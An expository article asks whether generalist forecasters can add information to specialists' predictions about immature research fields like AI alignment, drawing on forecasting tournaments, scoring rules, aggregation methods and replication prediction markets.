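# Can generalist forecasters predict the results of immature technical research?

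## What the question asks and how forecasts are scored

Forecasting research means putting a probability on what scientists will find, or on whether a result they have already announced will hold up. Such forecasts would be useful to governments, charities and companies, which must choose among proposals for research that their own staff cannot do and often cannot understand. These funders usually ask other researchers for advice, through peer review or an advisory panel. But those researchers' careers may depend on the answer, and their advice helps little when they disagree about what good work looks like.

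Generalist forecasters make predictions on many subjects, without specialist training in the one they are asked about. Some are very good at predicting political events, but it is much less clear whether they can predict anything useful about a field whose researchers have not yet agreed on methods or measures of success. People often describe AI alignment, roughly the attempt to make AI systems act as humans intend, as such a field.

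### Generalists, superforecasters and specialists

The evidence that some generalists forecast well comes largely from one tournament about world politics. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes a tournament as a level playing field that shows which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities on which topics. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research funder inside the US intelligence community, ran this one from 2011 to 2015 with five university-led teams. According to *The Superforecasters*, an article in Luckbox magazine, IARPA stopped funding all but one team after the second year.

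That team was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania with thousands of online volunteers. The volunteers were not representative of the public. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives their average age as forty; 83% were men and 57% had postgraduate training. Each year the project picked out the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters, and grouped them into teams for the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, across hundreds of questions and two years in a row, the superforecasters did not slip back towards the average, even though part of anyone's good year is luck.

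Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit the win to spotting talent, training people in probabilistic reasoning, having them work in teams, grouping the best together, and combining forecasts with new algorithms. So the record only partly reflects the skill of individual forecasters. The tournament covered geopolitical events, which are numerous and have outcomes a newspaper reader can usually check, and nobody in it had to predict the outcome of a laboratory's research programme.

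A specialist, or insider, is someone who does research in the field being forecast, so the label depends on the question. One of the superforecasters Luckbox mentions is a mathematics professor, who would be a specialist on a conjecture in their own area but a generalist on an election.

### What "pre-paradigmatic" means

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn calls an achievement that a scientific community accepts as the model for its further work a "paradigm". Before a field has one, rival schools compete. In Kuhn's example, the study of light before Newton, some writers took light to be particles that bodies give off, some a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and some an interaction between the medium and something the eye emits. Each school treated the phenomena it could best explain as central, and each author started again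 from the foundations. Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century was similar. One group took attraction and friction as basic and put off studying conduction, while another began from conduction and had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion.

A pre-paradigmatic field is one whose researchers do not yet agree on basic concepts, methods or what counts as a result. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn conceded that the early schools had paradigms of a sort. On this revised view, a mature field has a paradigm that identifies solvable puzzles and guarantees that a clever enough practitioner will solve them. That guarantee is very useful to a forecaster because, in a mature field, the fact that able people are working on a problem is evidence that an answer will come.

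Forecasting is harder in an immature field, partly because there are few past cases to learn from. A person who knows nothing about a subject can usually start from the base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. A young field offers few such events, and its researchers may not agree on which ones are of the same kind. Researchers also disagree about how to measure results. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) argue in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* that a realistic intervention can promote alignment under one definition and work against it under another, so the question "Will this method improve alignment?" may have two correct answers, depending on the definition.

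Researchers also reinterpret results afterwards. According to Kuhn, accepting Ohm's law meant redefining "current" and "resistance", because the law could not have been right under the older definitions. Someone who had bet on the law using those definitions might have lost the bet despite understanding the physics.

Lastly, someone has to decide how the question came out. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked a distinguished physicist and an eminent chemist whether a single helium atom is a molecule. The chemist said yes and the physicist said no, both without hesitation. In a mature specialty the professional community decides, but a field of competing schools has several communities, which may reach different verdicts. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) goes further, arguing that at a given moment most alignment research could be correct, or most of it incorrect, without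 anyone being able to tell which.

The independent researcher John Wentworth calls alignment pre-paradigmatic in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, quoting Kuhn on optics. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic* uses the same label but adds that researchers do at least agree on a cluster of problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the study of how neural networks work inside lacks "paradigmatic clarity". However, a participant in *Conversation about paradigms* doubts that people who use the label share a precise meaning for it, and some researchers think parts of the field are well past the pre-paradigmatic stage.

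The disagreement affects funding. In the comments under the same post, Wentworth guessed that he and Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher who evaluates grant applications, would rank applications very differently but mostly agree on which deserved any funding. A generalist who wanted to copy the insiders' rankings would have to choose which insider to follow.

### Polls, markets and resolution

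A common way to turn many opinions into one probability is to poll people and combine their estimates, for instance by taking the median. The Good Judgment Project also "extremized" its combined forecasts, pushing them closer to 0 or 1. The reasoning is that when people hold different pieces of the evidence, each is rightly cautious, but their average is more cautious than the evidence as a whole warrants.

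A prediction market uses money instead. Robin Hanson's *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990) explains it with a bet on whether it will rain on Monday. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10, one worth $10 if it rains and the other worth $10 if it does not. The bank runs no risk, since exactly one coupon will pay. Holders then trade the coupons separately, and if the rain coupon sells for $3.20, the market's probability of rain is 32%. A trader who believes the chance is 50% expects to gain $1.80 on each coupon bought at that price, and their buying raises the price.

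Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* compared several science markets with specialists' views in June 2026. On the trading site Polymarket, the chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record stood at 34%, against 28% in the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's own projections. Bets on a hantavirus pandemic matched specialist opinion less closely. The price implied a 19% chance after news of an outbreak on a cruise ship, then fell to 5%, while an infectious-disease researcher called the chance "very, very low". Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets, warned that they are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge. Even the closer match on climate is weak evidence that traders added information, because they can read the specialist's projections too. Testing whether generalists add information requires comparing the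 accuracy of forecasts made with and without them.

Polls and markets both need resolution, which means deciding how a question came out under rules fixed in advance. This is easy when a temperature record settles the question. In Hanson's scheme, an author writes the possible answers and a judging organisation agrees beforehand to choose among them. The judges may split their verdict. If they are 98% in favour of an answer, a coupon for that answer pays 98% of its face value.

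### The Brier score and the log score

Once a question has resolved, the forecast can be scored with a rule such as the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a drug trial an 80% chance of success scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it succeeds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. The Good Judgment Project used Brier's original version, which adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no" and so doubles these scores on a yes-or-no question.

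The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms the same forecast earns ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the trial succeeds and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it fails. The two rules differ most over confident mistakes:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
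| 99% | 0.0001 | −0.01 |
| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | −1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | −4.61 |

The worst possible Brier score is 1, but log scores have no lower limit, so a forecaster who gives an event zero probability scores minus infinity if it happens.

Under both the Brier score and the log score, forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Let p be the probability a forecaster believes and q the one they announce. Their expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the final term, which is zero when q equals p. A similar argument works for the log score.

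Scores mean little without a comparison on the same questions. If a type of event happens one time in ten, a person who always says 10% will average a Brier score of 0.09 while knowing nothing but the base rate. Small samples also mislead. If events happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will beat one who always says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question, and will score worse whenever the event fails to happen. That average advantage reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 340 independent questions. Tournaments on world politics can supply hundreds of questions, but a young research field may resolve only a handful in a year, which is too few to tell two decent forecasters apart.

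### Hanson's proposal to bet on science

Hanson quotes a bet on an open scientific question proposed in about 1651. Physicians whom the British medical schools had shut out offered to divide several hundred patients by lot, have each side treat half, and count the funerals, for a stake of 300 florins. Hanson's own proposal, "idea futures", would have made such bets routine. He complained that academics are rewarded for telling a good story rather than for being right, and he wanted a betting market on most disputed scientific questions, with journalists and officials treating the price as the current consensus.

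Continental drift illustrates his idea. Alfred Wegener published the theory in 1915, his contemporaries called it impossible, and geologists accepted it only in the 1960s. With a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance of being proved right. His opponents would then have had to leave the estimate at 20% or bet money to lower it.

Hanson also wanted funders to subsidise questions instead of people. In an invented example, a foundation pays for a market on whether the neutrino's mass exceeds a certain value. A laboratory spends $300,000 measuring the mass and concludes that the chance of it exceeding that value is at most 0.1%, while the market price implies 4%. The laboratory quietly bets against the high mass, publishes its result, and sells its position after the price falls, for a gain of $400,000.

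Hanson worked through more than thirty objections. The most important one for immature fields is that betting only works for clear-cut questions, like horse races. He replied that every system of rewards needs some arbiter of quality, so a subject that is hard to bet on is also hard to peer-review. He thought most scientific controversies are eventually settled, and that traders could estimate in advance which ones would not be. For doubtful cases, he suggested letting judges rule a question too vague to decide, and he advised keeping questions close to direct observation.

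The reply is fair to peer review, but it does not solve the problem of forecasts that never resolve. A funder can act on a reviewer's opinion that nobody ever checks, but a forecast that never resolves can't be scored, and without scores nobody can know whose forecasts deserve attention. Hanson acknowledged that some past questions may rest on concepts that no longer make sense, as happened with the older meaning of electrical "current". The advice to stay near observation can also steer a market away from the questions a funder most wants answered.

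Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) raises a different objection. It argues that only an experiment yields real information about a hypothesis, so most traders, who will not have run one, contribute opinion. Hanson's neutrino laboratory partly answers this, because there the market pays for an experiment. Generalists will not run experiments, though, so the case for them has to rest on their reading the existing evidence better than other people do.

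### Three kinds of forecast about research

How much evidence a forecaster can read depends on the question. If the question is whether a published claim holds, the paper already exists, and a careful outsider can look at the sample size and the strength of the effect. The question resolves when someone repeats the study. Hanson's paper led to a well-known test of this kind, a market on which psychology studies would fail to replicate. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), the economist Anna Dreber was telling friends about a psychology result that she found "cute, but unlikely to be true" when one of them brought up Hanson's paper.

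Forecasters can instead predict the result of a planned study. They have only the study's design and any similar earlier work to go on. But the researchers have usually chosen their measure in advance, so the question can resolve clearly even in an unsettled field where people may disagree about what the result means.

Forecasting when a problem will be solved, or whether it ever will be, is harder. In June 2026 Polymarket prices implied a 3% chance that a quantum computer would derive the private key of an existing Bitcoin address by the end of the year, and a 16% chance by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought those dates were probably too optimistic. Chloe Martindale, who studies cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers, said the breakthrough the machines still need could come this year or in 30 years. Everyone would recognise a stolen key, but there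 is no such test for whether alignment has been solved. A funder who wants a forecast that can be scored will therefore often have to ask about a particular experiment, then decide how much they can infer from its result about the larger problem.

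## How to tell added information from repetition

Suppose specialists put the chance that an experiment will succeed at 80%, and generalists also say 80%. If the generalists based their forecast on different evidence, a funder should be more confident than either group. If they read the specialists' papers and repeated the conclusion, their forecast adds no information. Knowing what makes one forecaster more accurate than another helps to tell these cases apart.

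### Bias, information and noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) traces differences in accuracy to three sources. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecaster's evidence that bears on the outcome. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

They illustrate this "BIN" model with a fair coin. A researcher flips it twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads, which has a base rate of 25%. The Brier scores below follow from their example (lower is better):

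| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Also sees the first flip (information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks heads comes up 60% of the time (bias) | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Mistakes an unrelated flip for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

The informed forecaster and the noisy one predict 0% and 50% equally often, so the only way to tell which of them knows something is to compare their forecasts with the outcomes over many rounds.

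For real events, the model represents everything bearing on an event as a total, Z*, and the event happens if Z* is positive. Each forecaster has their own total, Z, from whatever they noticed. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z*. Information is the covariance of Z with Z*, which ranges from 0 (ignorance) to 1 (omniscience). Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance. The forecaster announces the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them and there would be none to measure.

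Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They reworded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. On 140 questions, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.08, against 0.19 for untrained people working alone. The model estimates that the superforecasters' lower noise, or random error, made their expected score 23.5% lower than the untrained group's, while lower bias contributed a further 15.0% and better information 8.1%. The superforecasters had better information (0.60 against 0.32), but about half of their advantage came from lower noise.

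Part of this follows from how the project chose them, because a noisy forecaster is unlikely to finish in the top 2%. The noise term may also include systematic errors that the model leaves out, although the method recovered the right values from simulated data. A bigger problem for technical research is that IARPA picked varied questions so that specialised knowledge would matter little, and the comparison group was untrained volunteers. Lack of information could reduce generalists' accuracy much more on a question about a particular experiment. Reducing noise is also not always the main way to improve accuracy. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies the same decomposition to language models trained under different reward rules, and finds that the model rewarded with the Brier score improved mainly through information and bias, and little through noise.

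### What averaging can and cannot fix

A funder with several specialists can reduce the noise in their forecasts by averaging them. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation r. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of v(r + (1 − r)/n). Averaging ten forecasts cuts the variance to a tenth of v if the errors are independent, but only to 55% of v if r is 0.5, and in that case adding more forecasters can't cut it below half.

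Shared sources raise r because people who read the same paper, trust the same senior researcher or want the same result tend to be wrong together. Averaging their forecasts doesn't remove the error they share. For example, *Experts' earning forecasts* finds that financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings were still off by around 10% on average, in a consistent direction, one month before the companies announced their results.

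Averaging can also dilute knowledge. It treats all disagreement as random error, even when one forecaster is an outlier because they know something the others don't. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and drew more information from the crowd.

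The superforecasters' record is limited evidence that generalists would help a funder who already has a panel of specialists. Much of the superforecasters' advantage was over individual amateurs with noisy judgement, and averaging the specialists' forecasts would already remove much of their noise. Generalists can improve on that average only by correcting an error the specialists share or adding evidence the panel lacks.

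### Two forecasts of 80%

In the earlier example, the specialists and the generalists both gave an 80% chance of success. Assuming the chance was 50% before anyone looked at the evidence, the starting odds were 1 to 1. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so each group's evidence multiplied the starting odds by four. If the groups have independent evidence, the two factors multiply to give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the generalists repeated the specialists, there is only one factor of four and the probability stays at 80%.

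*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) proposes rules for updating on other people's probabilities, under which learning that someone agrees with you can make you more confident than either of you was before. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) shows that multiplying odds is a special case of its own method, correct when the evidence is independent and the starting odds are even.

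The log score shows how much is at stake in choosing the right reading (closer to zero is better):

| Forecast announced | Score if it succeeds | Score if it fails | Average if evidence is independent | Average if one group echoes the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.305 | −0.500 |
| 94% | −0.061 | −2.833 | −0.224 | −0.615 |

A forecast of 94% scores an average of 0.081 per question better than the lower forecast if the evidence is independent, and 0.115 worse if it is not. A funder choosing between the two should therefore pick 94% only if they think independence is at least 59% likely. If they think it is 50% likely, the best forecast is about 87%.

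One result can't settle whether the evidence is independent or an echo. The experiment succeeds 94% of the time if the evidence is independent and 80% of the time if it is an echo, so a success favours independence by a factor of only 1.18. A failure favours an echo by a factor of 3.4, but failures are uncommon in both cases. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take on average about 37 questions of this kind if the evidence were independent, or 26 if it were an echo. A young field may not resolve that many in several years.

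A person combining forecasts needs to know where the forecasters got their evidence, because the forecasts alone don't show whether it overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) give an example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin, then flips it. A forecaster who sees heads should give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the combined forecast should still be 2/3, but if they saw different flips of that coin and both came up heads, it should be 4/5. In both cases, the person combining the forecasts receives 2/3 twice.

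### What extremizing assumes

Extremizing, which the Good Judgment Project used on its combined forecasts, amounts to a guess about this overlap. One common method is to average the forecasters' log-odds and multiply the result by a factor. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), so 80% has log-odds of 1.39. If two forecasters both start at 50% and move to 80%, a factor of 1 leaves the combined forecast at 80%, which is correct if their evidence overlaps completely. A factor of 2 raises it to 94%, which is correct if their evidence doesn't overlap at all.

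Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, calculated how well rules for combining experts' estimates of a numerical quantity do in the worst case. They assumed diminishing returns, meaning that each extra piece of evidence is worth less than the one before. With two experts, averaging guarantees about 71% of the improvement that someone with all the evidence could achieve, and averaging then extremizing guarantees 76%. But no single extremizing factor is best in every case. The right amount ranges from none when the experts' evidence is identical to a lot when it is independent, and the person combining the forecasts may be unable to tell which applies.

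*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives another reason to extremize, which does not depend on overlap. Random errors near the ends of the scale mostly go towards the middle. Someone who should say 97% can slip to 80% but not to 114%, so these errors pull the average, but not the median, towards 50%.

Neyman and Roughgarden push the combined forecast away from the prior, the estimate before anyone has seen the evidence, rather than away from 50%. This makes a large difference for research questions. Suppose that only 10% of experiments of some type succeed, and two groups with independent evidence each give a new one a 30% chance. Since both groups' evidence raised their estimates well above the base rate, the correct combined forecast is 62%. A rule that pushes forecasts away from 50% would instead lower the 30% to about 16%. In an immature field with no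 agreed base rate, a funder may not know whether to raise or lower the forecast.

One remedy is for forecasters to report how strongly their evidence points each way instead of the opinion they ended up with, as Overcoming Bias' *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* recommends. Two people can hold the same moderate opinion when one has a lot of evidence and the other almost none, and a listener should react to them differently.

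### A test for added signal

With enough resolved questions, a funder can estimate the overlap instead of guessing it. Let s be the specialists' forecast and g the generalists' forecast on the same question. The test is a logistic regression of the outcomes on both:

log-odds of success = a + b × log-odds(s) + c × log-odds(g)

In the 80% example, if the two groups have independent evidence, then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1, because the two log-odds add up to 2.77, a probability of 94%. If the generalists only repeat the specialists, then b = 1 and c = 0. So if c is near zero, the generalists added little or nothing to the specialists' forecasts, however accurate they were on their own. Economists call checking whether c is zero a test of forecast encompassing. *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts* (Clements and Harvey, 2006) develops versions of the test for both the Brier score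 and the log score.

The other two coefficients correct the specialists' own forecasts. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction-market prices, explains that a captures a general lean towards "yes" or "no", and that a slope above 1 means the prices stay too close to 50%. These corrections make the test strict. Suppose specialists are always too optimistic, and a generalist subtracts a fixed amount from the log-odds of every forecast they make. The generalist is more accurate than the specialists, but the regression can make the same correction with a, so it does not need g. That result is fair in an established field, where there is a long record from which to estimate a. In a young field nobody has that record, so a generalist who guesses the right discount has improved the forecast. A fair evaluation would report both the gain over the specialists' raw forecasts and the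 gain over their corrected ones.

A forecast can be nearly as accurate as another and still add no information to it. Pitcan (2026), in *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?*, built a statistical model of Italian football from 19 seasons of matches. It picked the right result 53.4% of the time, close to the betting market's 54.8%, but when he combined the two on the log-odds scale, the best weight for the model was zero. A second model, based on shots on target, improved on the first but also got zero weight beside the market, so bettors had already taken both kinds of evidence into account.

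The AI system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) added information to the prices on a set of heavily traded prediction markets. Its Brier score of 0.126 was clearly worse than the market's 0.111, but the best mixture of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and scored 0.106. This test mixed probabilities instead of log-odds. A forecaster who is worse than the specialists can therefore still be worth consulting if they make different mistakes.

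The test has weaknesses that matter in small fields. Adding a second forecast always improves the fit to past questions at least slightly, so researchers have to estimate the weights on one set of questions and score them on another. Pitcan used 2,280 matches to estimate the weights and 2,660 to score them. If generalists copy the specialists exactly, the regression cannot estimate b and c separately, because only questions where the groups differ provide information about c. Generalists who forecast a month later than the specialists may also look insightful because they have read the news in between.

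A positive c can also mislead. Clements and Harvey simulated cases in which the first forecast left out a factor that influenced the outcome. Sometimes the second forecast had a non-zero coefficient even though it was based on nothing that directly affected the outcome and was uncorrelated with the missing factor. It helped only by correcting a distortion in the first forecast. This doesn't matter to a funder who wants a more accurate forecast, but it means that a positive c doesn't by itself show that the generalists discovered something about the subject.

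### How an outsider could help, and how one could echo

The simplest thing a generalist can add is a base rate. Specialists know the details of a project but may neglect how often similar projects fail, whereas the Good Judgment Project trained forecasters to look for comparable past cases first. Generalists can also discount claims that insiders have reason to exaggerate. Both adjustments correct for bias, but they count as added signal under the regression only if the generalist adjusts forecasts more on some questions than on others.

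Generalists may also read more widely in a divided field, where members of competing schools may each follow mainly their own school's work. Someone who reads all of them can base a forecast on more evidence than any one specialist did, although a panel that includes every school would capture much of the same benefit. Generalists can also spot some signs of weak evidence without specialist training, such as a small sample or a p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect) just under the usual threshold. Checking for these signs is the most likely way for an outsider to find something the insiders have missed, but it requires a written result.

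Repeating an existing estimate is easier than forming one, so a generalist with little time may take a number from an abstract, a well-known insider's post or a market price and adjust it slightly to make it look like their own judgement. If fifty generalists do this with the same post, their forecasts together contain only the information in that post.

AI forecasters behave similarly. *JockeyBench* (2026) tested models on 324 horse races. Their accuracy differed widely when they could not see the betting odds, but once they could, their forecasts closely matched the odds. All the models then scored between 0.701 and 0.713 on a logarithmic measure, compared with 0.700 for the market. Models had to pay for evidence in this test, and those that saw the odds stopped buying any, so the test does not show what they would have done with free evidence.

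The AIA Forecaster experiments suggest that searching for evidence helps. On questions from public prediction markets, a language model that received the market price but could not search for news had a Brier score of 0.103, worse than the 0.096 it would have scored by copying the price. With both the price and a good search tool, the system scored 0.075. Generalists who are given only the specialists' number may make it worse, and they need time and material to investigate if they are to help. It is also safer to collect their forecasts before they see the specialists' number, because they may otherwise rely on it.

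### The baselines to beat

A forecast that adds information to the specialists' forecasts may still add nothing beyond a simple rule. One such rule is to predict no change, for example that a conflict will continue, a record will stand or an open problem will stay open. This rule is often right because most things that could happen in a given month do not. The BIN model estimates that about 20% of the 140 Good Judgment Project questions ended in a change. Someone who knew that rate and forecast 20% every time would have had a Brier score of 0.16, which is better than the untrained individuals' 0.19 but twice the superforecasters' 0.08.

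The other rule is trend extrapolation, which suits quantities that have been moving steadily. If a test score has risen by five points a year, the rule adds five points for next year. "Nothing changes" is a poor forecast on such a question, so a cautious generalist who leans towards the status quo will do badly. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Trend lines also fail, for instance when a test has a maximum score, but they are free, so paying a forecaster is justified only if the forecaster can beat them.

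A baseline that is too weak makes forecasters look skilled. Pitcan corrected his earlier football study, which had compared its 53% accuracy with the 33% expected from random guessing among a home win, a draw and an away win. Always choosing the home team would have been right about 44% of the time.

The regression can include a baseline as a third forecast alongside s and g. If c falls to zero when the baseline is included, the generalists contributed only the base rate or the trend. That might still help specialists who had ignored it, but the funder could have worked it out without the generalists. An immature field may have neither a base rate nor a trend. The first generalists to forecast in it may have to construct the baseline themselves, and that may be their most useful contribution.

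## Forecasts of whether published studies replicate

Unlike young fields, psychology and economics have hundreds of published results that other researchers have tried to replicate. Since 2012, researchers have collected forecasts of these attempts before the results came in and then scored them, producing the largest body of scored forecasts about research. Most of the forecasters were academics, but a few studies recruited students or members of the public. Their forecasts can be compared with a simple baseline, the strength of the statistical evidence that a published paper usually reports.

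### How a replication forecast works

A replication team chooses claims by fixed criteria, for example by taking every experiment of a certain type that a journal published in certain years, and usually tests one key finding from each paper. The team writes a plan for repeating the study, asks the original authors to comment on it, and typically recruits more participants than the original study had. A replication usually counts as successful if it finds an effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value below 0.05.

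Forecasters receive the original paper, the replication plan and the plan's statistical power, which is the chance that it would detect an effect of a given size. They first estimate in a survey the probability that each finding will replicate. They then trade contracts that pay out if a finding replicates. The markets described in *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) stayed open for up to two weeks.

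With only a few dozen traders, a buyer might wait a long time for a seller, so the organisers use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and moves the price after each purchase. Under the usual formula, a trader who moves the price from p to q ends up with b × log₂(q/p) points if the finding replicates and b × log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)) points if it does not. The larger the constant b, the more points it takes to move the price. With b at 100, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 70% gains 49 points if the finding replicates and loses 74 if it does not. Each payment is the difference between two log scores, so traders maximise their expected winnings by moving the price to their own estimate of the probability.

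Researchers usually count a final market price of 50% or more as a forecast of success and report the proportion of correct forecasts, so a price of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

### The first four projects

Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran the first of these markets, on the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which repeated experiments from three psychology journals. Camerer and colleagues then ran markets on laboratory economics (2016) and on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018). Forsell and colleagues (2019) covered Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology studies. Gordon and colleagues pooled all four studies. The last column below gives the score of someone who made the same forecast for every finding and happened to choose the more common outcome.

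| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct | Same forecast every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics (Camerer) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (Forsell) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

Overall, the forecasters had some ability to predict which findings would replicate, but their success was uneven. In economics, the markets were right no more often than a blanket prediction that every finding would replicate. In the first psychology project, the survey did worse than a blanket prediction that every finding would fail.

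Low prices were more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings that traders priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, while only 47 of the 72 priced at 50% or more replicated. Traders were too optimistic overall, with an average price of 63% when about half the findings replicated. The first two projects had limited statistical power and may have missed some real effects, which could explain part of the gap.

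Traders also reached their conclusions quickly. Gordon and colleagues found that 65% of the eventual reduction in error came within an hour of a market's opening, and 90% within the first 69 trades. This suggests traders relied mostly on what a reader notices on a first look at a paper.

### A rule that uses only the p-value

Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of results with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated (34 of 46), against 28% of weaker results (16 of 57). Someone who predicted that only the stronger results would replicate would therefore have been right 75 times out of 103, exactly as often as the markets.

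Replication Index's blog post *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) compares prediction markets with the p-value rule and its own R-Index. It concludes that the two rules do nearly as well as the markets and are much easier to apply to thousands of articles. It adds that the rules also often fail, and recommends combining all the studies on a question instead of forecasting whether a single study will replicate.

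Twardy, who led a larger forecasting project called Replication Markets, argues in *Predicting replicability* (2021) that 80–90% accuracy should be possible, because these were one-off markets whose traders got no feedback. The argument is plausible, because the Good Judgment Project could find its best forecasters only by scoring them on questions that resolved while it was running. Replication traders could not learn from feedback in this way, and organizers could not drop the weak ones.

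Prices are also finer-grained than a two-category rule, and they correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58, against 0.46 for the p-value categories). But traders could see the p-values, so prices partly reflect them. The pooled analysis reports the two correlations separately and does not test how much prices add to the prediction once the p-value is taken into account.

### Newer markets

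The first new market study of 2026, *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues), gave weaker results. Forecasters predicted whether well-known findings in social psychology and decision making would replicate when students at the University of Hong Kong repeated the studies. They saw the original article, the registered plan and a short summary. Sixteen of the 28 findings replicated (57%), while the average market price was 70% and the average survey answer 65%. Markets and surveys each got 18 right (64%), only two more than they would have by predicting that every finding would replicate.

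This study also shows that the comparison between markets and surveys depends on the score. The markets had a lower absolute error (the gap between forecast and outcome), at 0.40 against 0.46, but the Brier scores were almost level, at 0.22 and 0.24. Absolute error is a poor measure because it rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes p and announces q expects an error of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which is lowest at q = 1 if p is above one half and at q = 0 if p is below it. Market prices are usually more extreme than survey averages, so they tend to look better on this measure. Gordon and colleagues also used absolute error when they concluded that markets forecast better than surveys (0.384 against 0.423). In their data the markets were correct 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a difference that could easily be chance.

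Chandrashekar and colleagues had only 28 outcomes. Prices correlated at 0.08 with the outcomes in the first round of trading and at 0.56 in the second. They call their findings exploratory and say a p-value is the more practical tool because it requires no new data, even if it is slightly less accurate.

Markets look more useful when a funder only wants to rank studies. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the team would repeat the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. The random pair gave them a reason to bet on studies in the middle, since those bets might otherwise never have paid out. Ten of the top 12 replicated, but only four of the bottom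 12. This somewhat overstates the markets' accuracy, because the team left out most of the studies on which traders were undecided. Still, the prices would have helped a funder decide which results to check first.

### SCORE

The biggest test so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). According to The New York Times (2026), it grew out of a DARPA official's question about whether artificial intelligence could predict which studies to trust. Nobody could answer that without many more replications. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that 865 researchers worked on claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018.

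Tyner and colleagues published the replication results in April 2026, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They repeated work from 164 papers, and 49.3% of the papers replicated. The median effect was a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications.

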